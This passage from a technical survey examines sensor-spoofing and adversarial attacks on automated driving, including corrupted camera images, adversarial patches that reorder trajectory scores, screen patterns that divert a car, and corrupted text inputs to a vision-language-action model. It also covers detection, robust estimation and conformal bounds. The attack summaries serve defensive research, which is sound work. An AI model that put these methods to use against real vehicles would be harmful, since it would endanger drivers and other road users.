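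For a car with one camera, one lidar and one radar to tolerate an attack on any one sensor, the state must be recoverable after any two are removed, so each sensor alone would have to suffice. A lidar can measure gaps, and speeds from how the gaps change, but neither it nor a radar can detect whether a traffic light is red. A radar measures distance and closing speed well but is usually worse at placing a car in its lane. The three sensors therefore provide no protection for some parts of the state.

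Detection needs less redundancy. According to *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025), an attack is generally detectable only if the system remains observable after any $q$ sensors are removed. With three sensors, one of them compromised, any two must be enough to determine the system's state. Many cars might meet this condition for the gap to the vehicle ahead but fail the stricter one.

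Recovery can be slow even when it is possible. The ideal method searches for the smallest set of corrupted sensors that could explain the data, which Fawzi and colleagues point out is computationally intractable in general. They offer a faster method that minimises the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of sensors, but it can fail in cases that the ideal method solves. A car with only three sensors could try every combination.

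Fawzi and colleagues also proved that if any controller can stabilise the system under attack, an estimator can recover the system's state under the same attacks. Designers can therefore combine a resilient estimator with an ordinary controller. This is the most attractive result in the theory for engineers who don't want to change the planner, because it restores a form of the separation principle without assuming that errors are random.

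Noise weakens the guarantee. Tan and colleagues show that if every permitted set of honest sensors can locate the state to within $\delta$, the states that remain plausible under attack lie within $4\delta$ of the truth. If each of the three sensors alone could measure the gap to within 1 m, the guaranteed error bound would be 4 m, more than the 3.5 m used in the examples so far. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which studies radio networks, notes that estimation may get worse gradually while a safety guarantee that depends on it fails all at once.

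### Acting when several states remain plausible

If the sensor readings are enough to detect an attack but not to recover the true state, the car can still look for an action that is safe in every plausible state. Tan and colleagues do this with a control barrier function. Their filter uses a separate estimate from each group of sensors that could be uncorrupted, instead of an error bound around one estimate, and discards any group whose readings conflict with the vehicle's motion.

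In one simulation, a simple wheeled vehicle had five sensors, any three of which were normally enough to determine its state. The attacker controlled the two sensors that measured position and made their readings match those of an imaginary vehicle that had started in a slightly different direction. A remote controller that relied on those two sensors steered the real vehicle out of its permitted band. When a filter checked all ten groups of three sensors, the vehicle stayed inside the band.

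This was a single simulated attack, and the guarantee holds only if the filter can always find a safe action. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to verify in advance when the state cannot be fully recovered. For a car, one group of sensors might indicate a stopped vehicle ahead while another indicates a clear road and a lorry close behind. Hard braking would be safe in the first case but not the second. The simulated vehicle's sensors also could not determine its state when it stood still, as a road car does at red lights.

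*Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) addresses how much computation these calculations require. Some linear systems can be split into smaller parts, and a majority vote can then recover the state of each part. According to the paper, this shortcut fails when the attacker controls so many sensors that the state can't be uniquely determined.

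### The risks of stopping

If the car can no longer drive normally, it performs a *minimal-risk manoeuvre*, such as a controlled stop. The risk is minimal only compared with the alternatives, since stopping on a motorway can be dangerous. Braking from 25 m/s at 3 m/s² takes about 8 seconds and 104 m, and the car has to stay in its lane throughout, possibly using sensors it has just flagged as unreliable. Pulling onto the hard shoulder avoids blocking traffic but may require a lane change based on unreliable measurements of the gaps between vehicles. If the car stops in a live lane, a driver approaching at 25 m/s who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 90 m to stop. In fog or around a bend, the driver may not see the car from that far away.

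Research on recovery has given this problem limited attention. *SpecGuard* (2024), a recovery method for robotic vehicles, criticises earlier methods for concentrating on preventing crashes and large deviations. Its definition of safe recovery also requires the vehicle to follow its mission rules and not stall. However, it relies on other systems for detection and diagnosis, so it does not determine when a car should give up normal driving.

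The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how dangerous the fallback is. Suppose, for illustration, that one unexpected motorway stop in 100,000 leads to a fatal crash. A detector with one false alarm every 48 hours would then cause about $2\times10^{-7}$ fatal crashes per hour, 200 times Mobileye's target for the whole vehicle. Meeting the target would require no more than one false alarm in 10,000 hours, even if nothing else caused a fatal crash.

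If the noise were perfectly Gaussian, raising the limit in the chi-squared test from 2.5 m to about 3 m would achieve this. But spray, reflections and sudden braking by other drivers produce large residuals far more often than a Gaussian distribution predicts, so a real detector would need a higher limit. A stealthy attacker could then introduce larger errors without being detected.

An attacker may also want to set off the alarm. If the car stops whenever its sensors seriously disagree, an attacker can stop it with a crude laser or a jammer, without knowing anything about the planner. A graded response makes this attack less rewarding. The car could first leave more distance, refuse optional lane changes and ignore the suspect sensor, and stop only if the remaining sensors are no longer enough to drive safely. But a car that has dropped one of three sensors can't settle a disagreement between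 the other two, so it should use the time it has gained to reach a safe place to stop.

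## The case for driving directly from sensor data

All the approaches so far give the planner some form of perceived state. Other researchers remove that step by training a neural network to turn sensor data into a trajectory, without requiring it to produce intermediate estimates such as a gap of 30.5 m. Engineers call such a system *end-to-end*.

### Why the interface might be the problem

Suppose a blurred image is equally consistent with gaps of 25 m and 36 m. Perception software that reports the average gives the planner 30.5 m, which is above the 30.0 m minimum in the earlier RSS example, but in half of such cases the actual gap is 25 m and the car is much too close.

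Let $o$ be the raw sensor data, $x$ the true state and $c(x,a)$ the cost of taking action $a$ in that state. A planner that relies on certainty equivalence solves the first problem below. A network trained on enough examples can approximate the second:

$$\min_a\ c(\hat{x}(o),a)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_a\ \mathbb{E}\left[c(x,a)\mid o\right].$$

If the penalty is 1 for braking unnecessarily and 100 for failing to brake at 25 m, then the expected penalty is 0.5 for braking and 50 for carrying on. The network should therefore brake, even though it never determines which gap is real.

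Engineers could also pass both gaps and their probabilities to an ordinary planner, but they would have to decide in advance which uncertainties to describe. In an end-to-end system, training determines what information reaches the final layers. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) give the usual argument for end-to-end systems, which is that separate modules pass their errors along and are not optimised together for driving.

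The expectation is the weak point because the network learns it from its training data. If blurred images often came with a car close ahead, the network learns to drive cautiously when it receives a blurred image. But if an attacker makes an occupied road look like the empty roads in the training data, nothing in its training would make the network drive cautiously.

### Two current designs

Transfuser, an end-to-end system that many researchers use as a baseline, combines camera images and lidar data into a list of 512 numbers. A second network turns these numbers into points for the car to drive through, and a conventional controller works out the steering, throttle and brakes. No single number in the list has to represent the distance to the car ahead.

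Predicting one path can go wrong when there are several good choices. If half the drivers in the training data passed a parked van on the left and half on the right, a network trained to minimise its average error may aim for the middle. Many newer planners avoid this by scoring a fixed set of candidate trajectories and choosing the one with the highest score. DiffusionDrive refines and scores 20 candidates, while the three versions of GTRS score 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. Two of the GTRS versions also score each candidate for collisions and for staying on the road, but the network predicts these scores instead of calculating them geometrically.

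*Vision-language-action* models take text as well as images, and some also write out their reasoning. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models produce a trajectory and a short explanation, for example that the vehicle is slowing down to keep its distance from the car ahead. Their developers intend the reasoning to guide the driving. Alpamayo 1 learned from examples, and Alpamayo 1.5 was trained further with reinforcement learning.

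Several of these systems drive well when they are not under attack. In the tests by Sahu and colleagues, Transfuser completed a 1,130 m route through dense simulated traffic without a collision or traffic violation. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) found that DiffusionDrive caused a collision in about 1 per cent of recorded scenes. These results show that a car can drive without the interface, but they don't show that removing it improves the driving, because neither test included a modular system for comparison.

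### Corrupted cameras in closed loop

Sahu and colleagues tested Transfuser and a similar system, Interfuser, in the CARLA driving simulator. Their attacker could neither query the models nor see their parameters, and could corrupt only the cameras, not the lidar or other sensors. The attacks blurred the images, added coloured strips or inserted traces of objects that were not there.

The *driving score* is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. Hitting another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, and running a red light multiplies it by 0.7. With every frame blurred, Transfuser's score fell from 100 to 0.13. It had 11 collisions, ran three red lights and got stuck after 65 per cent of the route. Blurring one frame in eleven, or about two a second, caused two collisions, which reduced the score to 36.

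Transfuser had accurate lidar data throughout these runs. Its training probably didn't teach it to rely on the lidar when the cameras failed, because the two normally agree. Joint training can teach a network to combine sensors without teaching it when to discount one of them.

The weaker attacks had less consistent effects. Strong coloured strips in every frame stopped Transfuser after about 3 m, but the same strips in every fourth frame left its score at 100. Five of the 36 attacked runs matched or beat the unattacked run of the same system. The tests used one route and apparently one run per setting, so a fall from 100 to 60 could be due to a single chance collision. The collapse under continuous blur is much too large to be explained by chance.

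The researchers also built a detector that compares the overlapping views of three cameras and two successive frames from each. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a graphics processor. Training and test images came from different routes, but the detector had trained on the same three attacks used in the test, and the attacker did not know about the detector. Methods trained only on normal images recognised the blur but could not distinguish clean images from those with false objects.

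There were no false alarms among 1,780 clean samples, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.17 per cent. At 20 frames a second, that rate would mean about two false alarms a minute if the frames were independent. Sahu and colleagues suggest that an alarm could hand control to a backup system, but they leave that for future work.

### Changing which trajectory wins

Bouzidi and colleagues gave their attacker full access to DiffusionDrive and the three GTRS planners. In the main test, the attacker could change each pixel of the front-camera image by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels. In another test, they digitally added a printed-looking patch to the back of a nearby vehicle. The table shows the percentage of scenes in which the planner caused a collision.

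| Planner | Pixel test, no attack | Pixel test, attacked | Patch test, no attack | Patch test, attacked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 13.6 |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3 | 50.7 | 9.3 | 10.7 |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5 | 45.0 | 2.6 | 9.1 |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9 | 25.8 | 0.7 | 2.9 |

The paper's conclusion reports a highest collision rate of 60.4 per cent, but that figure matches GTRS-DP's rate of leaving the road in the results table. The patch was much less effective than the pixel changes, partly because one patch had to work in many scenes. A random patch raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate to only 2.2 per cent, so most of the increase under the designed patch came from its pattern.

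The planner chose one trajectory for each recorded scene, and a simulator worked out where the car would go. *Off the Rails* calls this a closed-loop evaluation, but the planner never received new images showing the result of its choice, so the test was open-loop. A real planner might correct a bad choice a tenth of a second later, unless the attack continued.

The attack works by changing the order of the scores. If a safe trajectory scores 2.0 and a dangerous one 1.7, the attacker can reverse them by moving each score by just over 0.15. Let $m$ be the difference in scores, $\epsilon$ the largest change to a pixel, and $L$ a Lipschitz constant that holds for every score. The safe trajectory is certain to stay ahead if

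$$m>2L\epsilon .$$

Bouzidi and colleagues treat the opposite condition as enough for an attack to succeed. That doesn't follow, because $L$ is only an upper bound on how far a score can move, and an attacker may not be able to reach it. The inequality is more useful to a defender, who can use it to prove that a choice will not change. However, Bouzidi and colleagues note that such constants are usually very large for deep image networks, so the proof would cover only tiny changes to the input.

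The safety scores didn't prevent the collisions. They depend on the same image features as the rest of the planner, so one corrupted image can make a dangerous path look attractive and safe. GTRS-Dense, which uses these scores, was the planner most resistant to altered pixels, but GTRS-Aug uses the same kind of scores and still caused collisions in 45 per cent of scenes.

### Diverting a car without a crash

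*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack meant to send a car to the wrong destination rather than make it crash. In CARLA, the attacker drove ahead of the victim and displayed patterns on a screen, changing them according to how the victim steered.

The attack targeted SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, and TCP, a smaller end-to-end planner. Each reached the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. The attack succeeded less often on longer routes. SimLingo reached the attacker's destination on 12 of 13 routes with one junction and 10 of 13 with three. The attacker knew the models' weights but not the planned route or the models' live outputs.

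Only 73 per cent of the pattern changes turned SimLingo's steering in the intended direction. The attack could still work because the attacker observed each error and corrected it, as a feedback controller would. The success rate of a single pattern would therefore understate the risk.

The diverted cars also drove fairly normally. In a comparison on the same routes, they ran no red lights, missed two of five stop signs, and braked hard less often than cars not under attack. A rule such as the RSS distance check would flag little, since a car can keep a safe gap while driving to the wrong destination. Comparing the car's satellite position with its planned route should expose the diversion, though perhaps only after the first wrong turn.

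Sun and colleagues tested one image-processing defence that smooths out suspicious patches. It reduced successful diversions of TCP from 13 of 14 to 9 of 14, but in four of the five failed attacks the car had already covered at least 98 per cent of the attacker's route.

### When the reasoning and the driving disagree

Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonBreak*, corrupted only the text that Alpamayo receives and left the camera images unchanged. They changed capital letters, scrambled words and added typing errors, as a poor speech-recognition system might. The attacker had no access to the model's parameters. In the closed-loop test, which used 50 simulated clips, they applied one random corruption to each call to the model.

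The attack changed the trajectory in 72.0 per cent of clips with Alpamayo 1 and 48.0 per cent with Alpamayo 1.5. A clip counted as changed if the car strayed at least 0.5 m further from the reference path than it had with clean text, for at least four steps in a row, whether or not it crashed. With a threshold of 3 m, the figures fell to 32 and 20 per cent. Successful attacks on Alpamayo 1 added about three or four collisions.

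Even the lower figures may include some random variation. The researchers subtracted the error from a clean run, but two clean runs can differ. Repeating the clean runs would show how often a difference of 0.5 m or 3 m arises without any attack.

The written reasoning was a poor guide to what the car would do. In a separate open-loop test, an attacker who could try up to 100 corruptions per scene substantially changed Alpamayo 1's reasoning in 84 per cent of scenes, but moved its trajectory by the required metre in only 34 per cent. Because large changes in one often came without large changes in the other, an engineer who monitored the explanations would raise many false alarms and miss some dangerous trajectories.

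Teymoorianfard and colleagues also gave the model cleanly typed malicious instructions, which it mostly ignored. A simple program that corrected the text before the model received it roughly halved the success of attacks on Alpamayo 1's reasoning. This applies the secure-perception approach to text but does not protect against false images.

### What the attackers needed to know

Bouzidi and colleagues' results depend on the attacker having full access to the planner. The main route-diversion results also depend on knowing the model's weights, although Sun and colleagues tried patterns made for one version of TCP on two others. Across four routes in those tests, the cars followed between 79 and 100 per cent of the attacker's path. The versions were closely related, so this is weak evidence that the attack would work on an unfamiliar commercial system. In the other two studies, the attacker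 had no access to the model's parameters, and the closed-loop attacks did not search for the most damaging input.

None of the four studies tested a road vehicle. Sun and colleagues ran the only physical test, using a small Donkey Car indoors, with a phone as the attacker's screen and a TCP model running on a separate computer. A pattern meant to turn the car left produced an average steering angle of 20.5 degrees to the left, compared with almost none without a pattern. The car had no destination, so the test shows that the attack can control its steering, but not that it can divert a whole journey.

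### What the safety rules would need

Removing the interface also removes the quantities that the other defences use. The safe-distance formula needs a gap and two speeds, and a control barrier function needs a state. A bound of 3.5 m can be added to a required gap, but a bound of 8 brightness levels per pixel has no fixed equivalent in metres, because a change that small might have no effect on one image and hide a vehicle in another.

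A car can drive end-to-end and still keep a separate state estimate for safety. Interfuser does this in part. Besides the points to drive through, it predicts a map of nearby objects, which a safety controller uses to limit the car's actions. Sahu and colleagues credit this controller with making Interfuser less vulnerable than Transfuser. The controller also made the car so cautious that, even without an attack, it ran out of time after 74 per cent of the route. Interfuser's score still fell to 1.5 under continuous blur, probably because the object map came partly from the blurred cameras.

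One defence that Bouzidi and colleagues propose is a conventional geometric check between the chosen trajectory and the controls. They acknowledge that this check would need a reliable source of geometry while the car is driving. If that source were a radar that an attacker could falsify, a dangerous trajectory could pass the check, just as the false gap passed the RSS check in the earlier example.

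## Whether the possible errors can be bounded in advance

Three methods need a limit on the possible error, and none can establish whether that limit is right. A radar can check an end-to-end planner only if someone knows how wrong the radar might be. Measurement-robust barrier functions take the largest possible error as an input. Adversarial training needs a perturbation budget, such as the 3.5 m that Kim and colleagues chose.

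### Where a ball of fixed radius fails

Most of this work uses a *norm ball*, the set of all observations within a fixed distance of the true state. For a single gap, the ball is just an interval. With several variables, the distance has to combine them. If the state contains the gap and the lead car's speed, a ball of radius 3.5 contains every pair of errors for which

$$\sqrt{e_s^2+e_v^2}\le 3.5 .$$

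This formula adds metres to metres per second. It treats an error of 3.5 m and an error of 3.5 m/s as equally large, but in the earlier RSS example the first adds 3.5 m to the required gap and the second adds about 10.2 m. The set also depends on the units. If an engineer records speed in km/h, the same radius allows a speed error of less than 1 m/s. Dividing each variable by a typical error removes the units, but someone still has to choose the typical errors.

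A ball also applies to each frame separately, so it allows the 7 m jumps between frames described earlier. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, object that defending against such jumps can make a policy too cautious. They add a limit on how much the perturbation $p_t$ can change between steps:

$$\|p_{t+1}-p_t\|\le\bar\epsilon .$$

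In their tests on simulated robots, $\bar\epsilon$ was usually a fifth of the overall budget. With a budget of 3.5 m and ten frames a second, that would still let the gap error change by 0.7 m per frame, or 7 m/s. *TCRL* (2026) adjusts the limit at each step according to the size of the previous perturbation.

Every attack that satisfies the extra limit also lies inside the ball, so a policy that could withstand every attack in the ball would withstand these too. But for one policy hardened against the ball, the attack did the most damage at a limit of about 0.02 and less as the limit loosened. Loosening the limit only adds to the attacker's options, so the training program must have searched the larger set less well. Limiting the set to realistic attacks may therefore make the worst one easier to find, as well as ruling out impossible ones.

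The most serious defect of a ball is that every state in it has the same number of objects. It can include errors that shift a vehicle by 3.5 m, but not errors that delete or add one. No radius is large enough to cover the hidden stop signs, the vehicles that Tesla's cameras missed or the false vehicles created with lasers.

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks of this kind on image-based policies, where the false image changes the meaning of the scene. It proposes that existing attacks can achieve only two of three aims: changing the meaning, agreeing with earlier images and staying faithful to the real course of events. If that is right, checking observations against their history would make such attacks harder, but a new attack might achieve all three aims.

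### A set with separate limits

A more realistic set would limit each variable in its own units, restrict changes over time and count missing and invented objects. Let $x_{i,t}$ be the true state of vehicle $i$ at time $t$, and $e_{i,t}$ the error in its perceived state. Let $H_t$ be the vehicles that perception misses and $G_t$ the ghosts it reports. The perceived scene is then

$$\hat X_t=\{x_{i,t}+e_{i,t} : i\notin H_t\}\cup G_t .$$

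For each vehicle that perception still reports, the gap error $e^s$ and the speed error $e^v$ must satisfy

$$|e^s_{i,t}|\le\epsilon_s(x_{i,t}),\qquad |e^v_{i,t}|\le\epsilon_v(x_{i,t}),\qquad |e^s_{i,t+1}-e^s_{i,t}|\le r\,\Delta t .$$

The limits $\epsilon_s$ and $\epsilon_v$ depend on the true state, because a sensor may be accurate at 20 m and poor at 150 m. The gap error can change no faster than $r$, and $\Delta t$ is the time between frames. At most $n_H$ vehicles can be missing at once, each for no longer than $\tau_H$ seconds. At most $n_G$ ghosts can appear, and they must move as real vehicles could and appear only where the attack equipment can place them.

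For errors in gap and speed, this set can require less caution than the ball. In the slow lidar attack, the gap error reached 3.5 m but changed by only 0.5 m/s, and the RSS rule needed about 5 m of extra distance. With the ball of radius 3.5, the rule needs about 10.8 m, because the ball allows much larger speed errors.

Missing vehicles are much more costly. If an attacker can hide the lead car for one second just as it starts to brake, the response time in the formula rises from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and the required gap from 30.0 m to

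$$37.5+2.25+65.3-39.1\approx 66.0\ \text{m}.$$

A planner with memory could do better by assuming that the vanished car is still there and that the car is braking hard. But it would then also brake whenever the tracker briefly lost a car. If $\tau_H$ has no limit, any road that appears empty could contain a stopped car, and no following distance would help.

### Measuring each part on hardware

A test team could measure $\epsilon_s$ and $\epsilon_v$ by fitting two cars with survey-grade satellite receivers and inertial sensors and driving them on a closed track. Comparing the true gap and speed with the planner's input would give the error in each frame. The team would repeat the runs at different distances, in different weather, and with lasers or printed patterns aimed at the sensors.

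The same recordings would give $r$ for ordinary errors. For attacks, the team could make the false offset grow faster with each run until the tracker rejected it. The fastest drift the tracker accepted would be $r$ for that attack and software.

For missing vehicles, the team should record how long each gap in detection lasts, since this can't be worked out from an average miss rate. For ghosts, it should record where they appear and how long the tracker keeps them. Where ghosts can appear depends on the equipment, because newer lasers cover a much wider angle.

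No team can test every situation equally thoroughly. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) models perception errors as random, with probabilities that depend on the state, and calculates how much each error adds to the closed-loop risk. Engineers can then collect more data where errors are most dangerous. For a car following another at 25 m/s, that would mean many more tests near a gap of 30 m than near 100 m.

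### Error rates from test data

The easiest way to bound a detector's errors is to run it on a recording with known contents, count the errors and assume that the error rate will be the same on the road.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, show that assumption can fail badly even without an attacker. They tested YOLOv8x, a detector that reports an object only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, on a public collection of driving images. They set the threshold on clear daytime images, allowing the detector to miss up to 20 per cent of objects. With the same threshold at night, it missed 28 to 36 per cent.

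Separate thresholds for night-time conditions brought the misses back within the budget, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A tracker would discard many of these, but lowering the threshold still reduces $H_t$ only by enlarging $G_t$, so a safety case is incomplete without both. A 20 per cent miss rate is also far too high for a safety guarantee, although an average over all the objects in an image does not show how often the detector misses the car directly ahead.

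### Perception contracts

A *perception contract* states which readings perception may produce in each true state. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) define it as a map $M$ that satisfies two conditions. Let $h(x,\omega)$ be the reading in state $x$ and environment $\omega$, such as fog or rain. Let $g$ be the controller, $f$ the vehicle's motion and $R$ a set of safe states. For every state in $R$ and every environment under consideration,

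$$h(x,\omega)\in M(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(x,g(y))\in R\ \text{ for every } y\in M(x).$$

*Conformance* means that real readings stay within the contract, and *correctness* means that the vehicle stays safe for any reading the contract allows. Engineers can sometimes prove correctness because they know the controller's code and have equations for the vehicle's motion. They have no equation for a neural network's error on a foggy image, so they test conformance on data.

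While driving, the car has the reading but not the true state, so Miao and colleagues invert the contract to find every state that could have produced the reading, which is the set a robust controller needs. For example, if the contract allows an error of 10 per cent of the true gap, a reading of 30.5 m means the true gap is between 27.7 and 33.9 m. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) proposes such a set as the interface between perception and control, so that engineers can pair any perception module with any controller that uses the same interface. Engineers would then still be able to design perception and control separately, which is what made certainty equivalence attractive.

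Miao and colleagues tested the idea on simulated camera-based cruise controllers in varied weather. They trained a network to estimate the set of possible states, then made the car act on the riskiest state in that set. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of the 45 scenarios in which the original system became unsafe, and trips took only 2.8 per cent longer on average. The researchers suggest that the correction failed in the other 12 because the estimated set did not always contain the true state, a failure of conformance.

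Testing conformance takes a great deal of data. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured rate is likely to be from the true rate. With $n$ independent samples and 99 per cent confidence, the shortfall is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 100}{2n}} .$$

If 10,000 readings all satisfy the contract, this shows only that at least 98.5 per cent of readings do. An exact calculation for zero failures raises this lower bound to 99.95 per cent. At ten independent frames a second, even the higher bound allows a violation about every three and a half minutes.

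The result also covers only the environments that the testers sampled. Experts choose which factors to include in the method of Miao and colleagues, whose tests did not include an attacker. Engineers could add a roadside laser of a certain power as a factor, but the contract would not cover a stronger laser.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses past errors to limit the next one, without assuming that errors follow a particular distribution. Suppose engineers collect 999 gap errors and sort them by size. If the 990th is 3.5 m, the method predicts that the next error will be no larger than 3.5 m, with a probability of at least 99 per cent. In general, for $N$ past errors and a permitted failure rate $\alpha$, the limit is the error with rank

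$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil .$$

The proof depends on *exchangeability*, which means that the errors are equally likely to occur in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so the chance that it exceeds the 990th is at most 10 in 1,000.

The same formula shows how much data a strict target needs. The rank cannot exceed $N$, so $\alpha$ cannot be smaller than $1/(N+1)$. If each sample is the largest error in an hour of driving, a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour requires about a billion hours of data. The guarantee is also an average over all conditions, so a limit that holds 99 per cent of the time overall might fail much more often in fog.

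In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) treat a whole run as one sample because successive frames are too alike to be exchangeable. They also divide the possible states into regions and calculate a separate error limit for each, since perception errors vary with the state.

In a simulation of a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar, most of the error occurred near a corner. The target was for errors to stay within the limits throughout 95 per cent of runs, and with nine regions they did so in 97.5 per cent. This let the researchers verify, at the target confidence, that the car would stay at least 20.95 cm from the walls, compared with 19.99 cm using the best limits based on time alone. The improvement is small, and the calculation took about nine days.

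In another simulation, the researchers blurred the camera images after training the perception network on clear ones. The limits still held in about 95 per cent of runs, because the calibration runs had the same blur. Conformal prediction can therefore work with poor perception, as long as the calibration data has the same flaws.

Many conformal methods for object detection do not count missed objects. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) enlarges each predicted obstacle until it covers the real one, then passes it to a safety controller. If the detector misses an obstacle, the method has no prediction to enlarge. Taylor and colleagues explain that methods that calibrate the detector's confidence threshold, including their own, can cover misses in the guarantee.

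### Conformal prediction under attack

An attacker breaks exchangeability by looking for an input that produces an unusually large error. The new error is far more likely to take the highest rank than any other rank, so the proof fails at its first step. Including attacked samples in the calibration data helps only if future attacks resemble them and are no more frequent. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that an attacker can also make the prediction useless without breaking the guarantee. If the predicted range for the gap is 5 to 80 m, the car has to brake even though the range contains the true gap.

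Robust versions of conformal prediction restore the guarantee when the attacker can change the input only by a limited amount. Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, use software to calculate how far a neural network's output can move when an attacker changes its input by at most $\epsilon$, then widen the prediction by that amount. In a simplified example, suppose that without an attack the network's estimate of a gap is within 1.5 m of the true gap with 99 per cent confidence, and that an attack can move the estimate by at most 2 m. The true gap then lies within 3.5 m of the attacked estimate, with the same confidence.

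The size of the prediction sets depends on how precisely the software can analyse the network. Exact analysis is slow, and faster methods may greatly overestimate how much the output can change. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, found that an earlier robust method for classifying images returned every possible label. Their improvements made the sets up to 16.9 times smaller. Jeary and colleagues obtained smaller sets than earlier methods in their own tests, on image classification and simulated control tasks, while keeping coverage above the target.

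Even a perfect analysis needs a limit on how much the attacker can change the input. Robust conformal prediction turns a bound on pixel changes into a bound on error in metres, but someone still has to justify the bound on pixel changes. A small limit on each pixel would not cover a printed patch, which changes a few pixels a lot. Guarantees about missed objects are even harder to obtain. According to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), robust conformal risk control requires the worst possible loss for every calibration sample, and finding it is a difficult certification problem.

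### Limiting the rate instead of the size

*Resilient Control of Switched Vehicle Platoons under False Data Injection Attacks* (Eslami and Yu, July 2026) presents a controller for a line of vehicles that send each other their positions, speeds and accelerations by radio. An attacker can add errors to every message. These errors can grow without limit, but their rate of change must stay below some finite number $\bar d$, which the controller does not need to know.

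Each vehicle also sends an auxiliary signal calculated from its true state. In the simplest design, this signal tends towards a multiple of the state, and the multiple alternates between two values on a schedule that the sender and receiver share. Suppose the multiples are 1 and 2, and an attacker adds 10 m to the reported position. To hide this, the attacker must add 10 to the auxiliary signal while the multiple is 1 and 20 while it is 2. A constant or slowly changing attack cannot make this switch, so the receiver can estimate the false amount and subtract it.

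Eslami and Yu prove that the remaining error $\tilde x$ in this estimate eventually satisfies

$$\|\tilde x\|\le c_e\,\bar d ,$$

where the constant $c_e$ depends on the design of the estimator. If the false offset is constant, $\bar d$ is zero and the error disappears, whether the offset is 3 m or 300 m. If the attack changes twice as fast, the guaranteed limit on the error doubles.

In the simulations, a leader and seven followers drove at 20 m/s with gaps of 29 m, and the attacker falsified every radio link. When the false position swung slowly by 20 m or more in each direction, the smallest gap was 25.9 m with the defence and 3.6 m without it. When the false offset grew steadily by at least 0.35 m/s, the smallest gap was 25.9 m with the defence and 13.3 m without it. The controller kept working with every link under attack, whereas one that discards outlying messages would need some neighbours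 to send accurate data.

However, the error limit cannot be calculated if the rate $\bar d$ is unknown. The theorem proves that a limit exists, but not that it is smaller than the gap, and Eslami and Yu leave guarantees against collisions for future work. With the published settings, the paper's formula gives a $c_e$ of at least 5 seconds, so the guaranteed error limit for an attack that shifts the reported position by 1 m/s would be at least 5 m. The rate $\bar d$ is also a norm that combines changes in position, speed and acceleration, so it has the same problem with units as the ball.

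The assumption that errors change at a limited rate is also questionable for radio, because a message contains only numbers, which an attacker can change abruptly. After their start-up phase, the simulated attacks moved the false position at no more than about 1.3 m/s. A receiver could enforce a limit by discarding messages that imply an impossible acceleration, but an attacker could then block the link by sending such messages. The simulations also left out communication delays, lost messages and limits on braking.

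For sensors, a limit on how fast the error can change is easier to justify than a limit on its size, because a tracker can reject sudden jumps. But slow changes can accumulate into an offset that the tracker needs a second source of information, such as the auxiliary signal, to detect. A limit on size gives the designer a fixed margin from the start, so a useful set of possible errors would be defined by both limits.

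### Too small or too large

If the bound is too small, the proof doesn't cover everything the attacker can do. Suppose the planner allows for a gap error of 3.5 m but the attacker can cause an error of 5 m. In the earlier RSS example, the planner would accept a reported gap of 33.5 m when the true gap is 28.5 m. In the worst case, the car would hit the one ahead at about 4 m/s, even though every step of the proof was correct.

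If the bound is too large, the car cannot use ordinary gaps. Allowing the lead car to vanish for one second raises the required gap to 66 m, well above the 48 m at which the IDM settles, and allowing three seconds raises it to 146 m. A bound that holds 99 per cent of the time is a reasonable compromise for random errors, but an attacker can deliberately cause errors that fall in the other 1 per cent.

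Moderate errors in gap and speed can probably be kept within useful limits, because trackers and Doppler measurements can enforce some of those limits. There is much less reason to think that failures to detect a vehicle can be limited too. Nobody has shown how long an attacker can hide a car from a production vehicle with all its sensors working.

It is also unclear who could certify the limits. The manufacturer can record the planner's input, but it has an interest in choosing attacks that its own car withstands. An independent laboratory would need those recordings and its own attack equipment. Its certificate would have to name the equipment and the software version, since better lasers or a new tracker could make the limits obsolete. The new UN rules do not prescribe such limits.

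The closed-track test described earlier could settle much of the dispute. One team would use half of the runs to set and publish the limits, and another would try to produce errors outside them. If 300 independent attempts all failed, and the published limits added only about 5 m to the required gap, designers would have good reason to build those limits into the planner. But if the second team could hide the lead car for three seconds, a planner that relied on following distance alone would need a gap of 146 m.

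## Whether a robust decision is physically possible and still lets the car make progress

A car could keep a gap of 146 m on an empty motorway, but in traffic other drivers would move into it. Other cautious responses fail because they require more grip or braking force than the car has.

### What tyres and actuators allow

A tyre uses the same grip for braking and cornering. The usual approximation is the *friction circle*. With $a_x$ for acceleration along the car, $a_y$ for acceleration sideways, $\mu$ for the friction coefficient and $g$ for gravity, the limit is

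$$\sqrt{a_x^2+a_y^2}\le\mu g .$$

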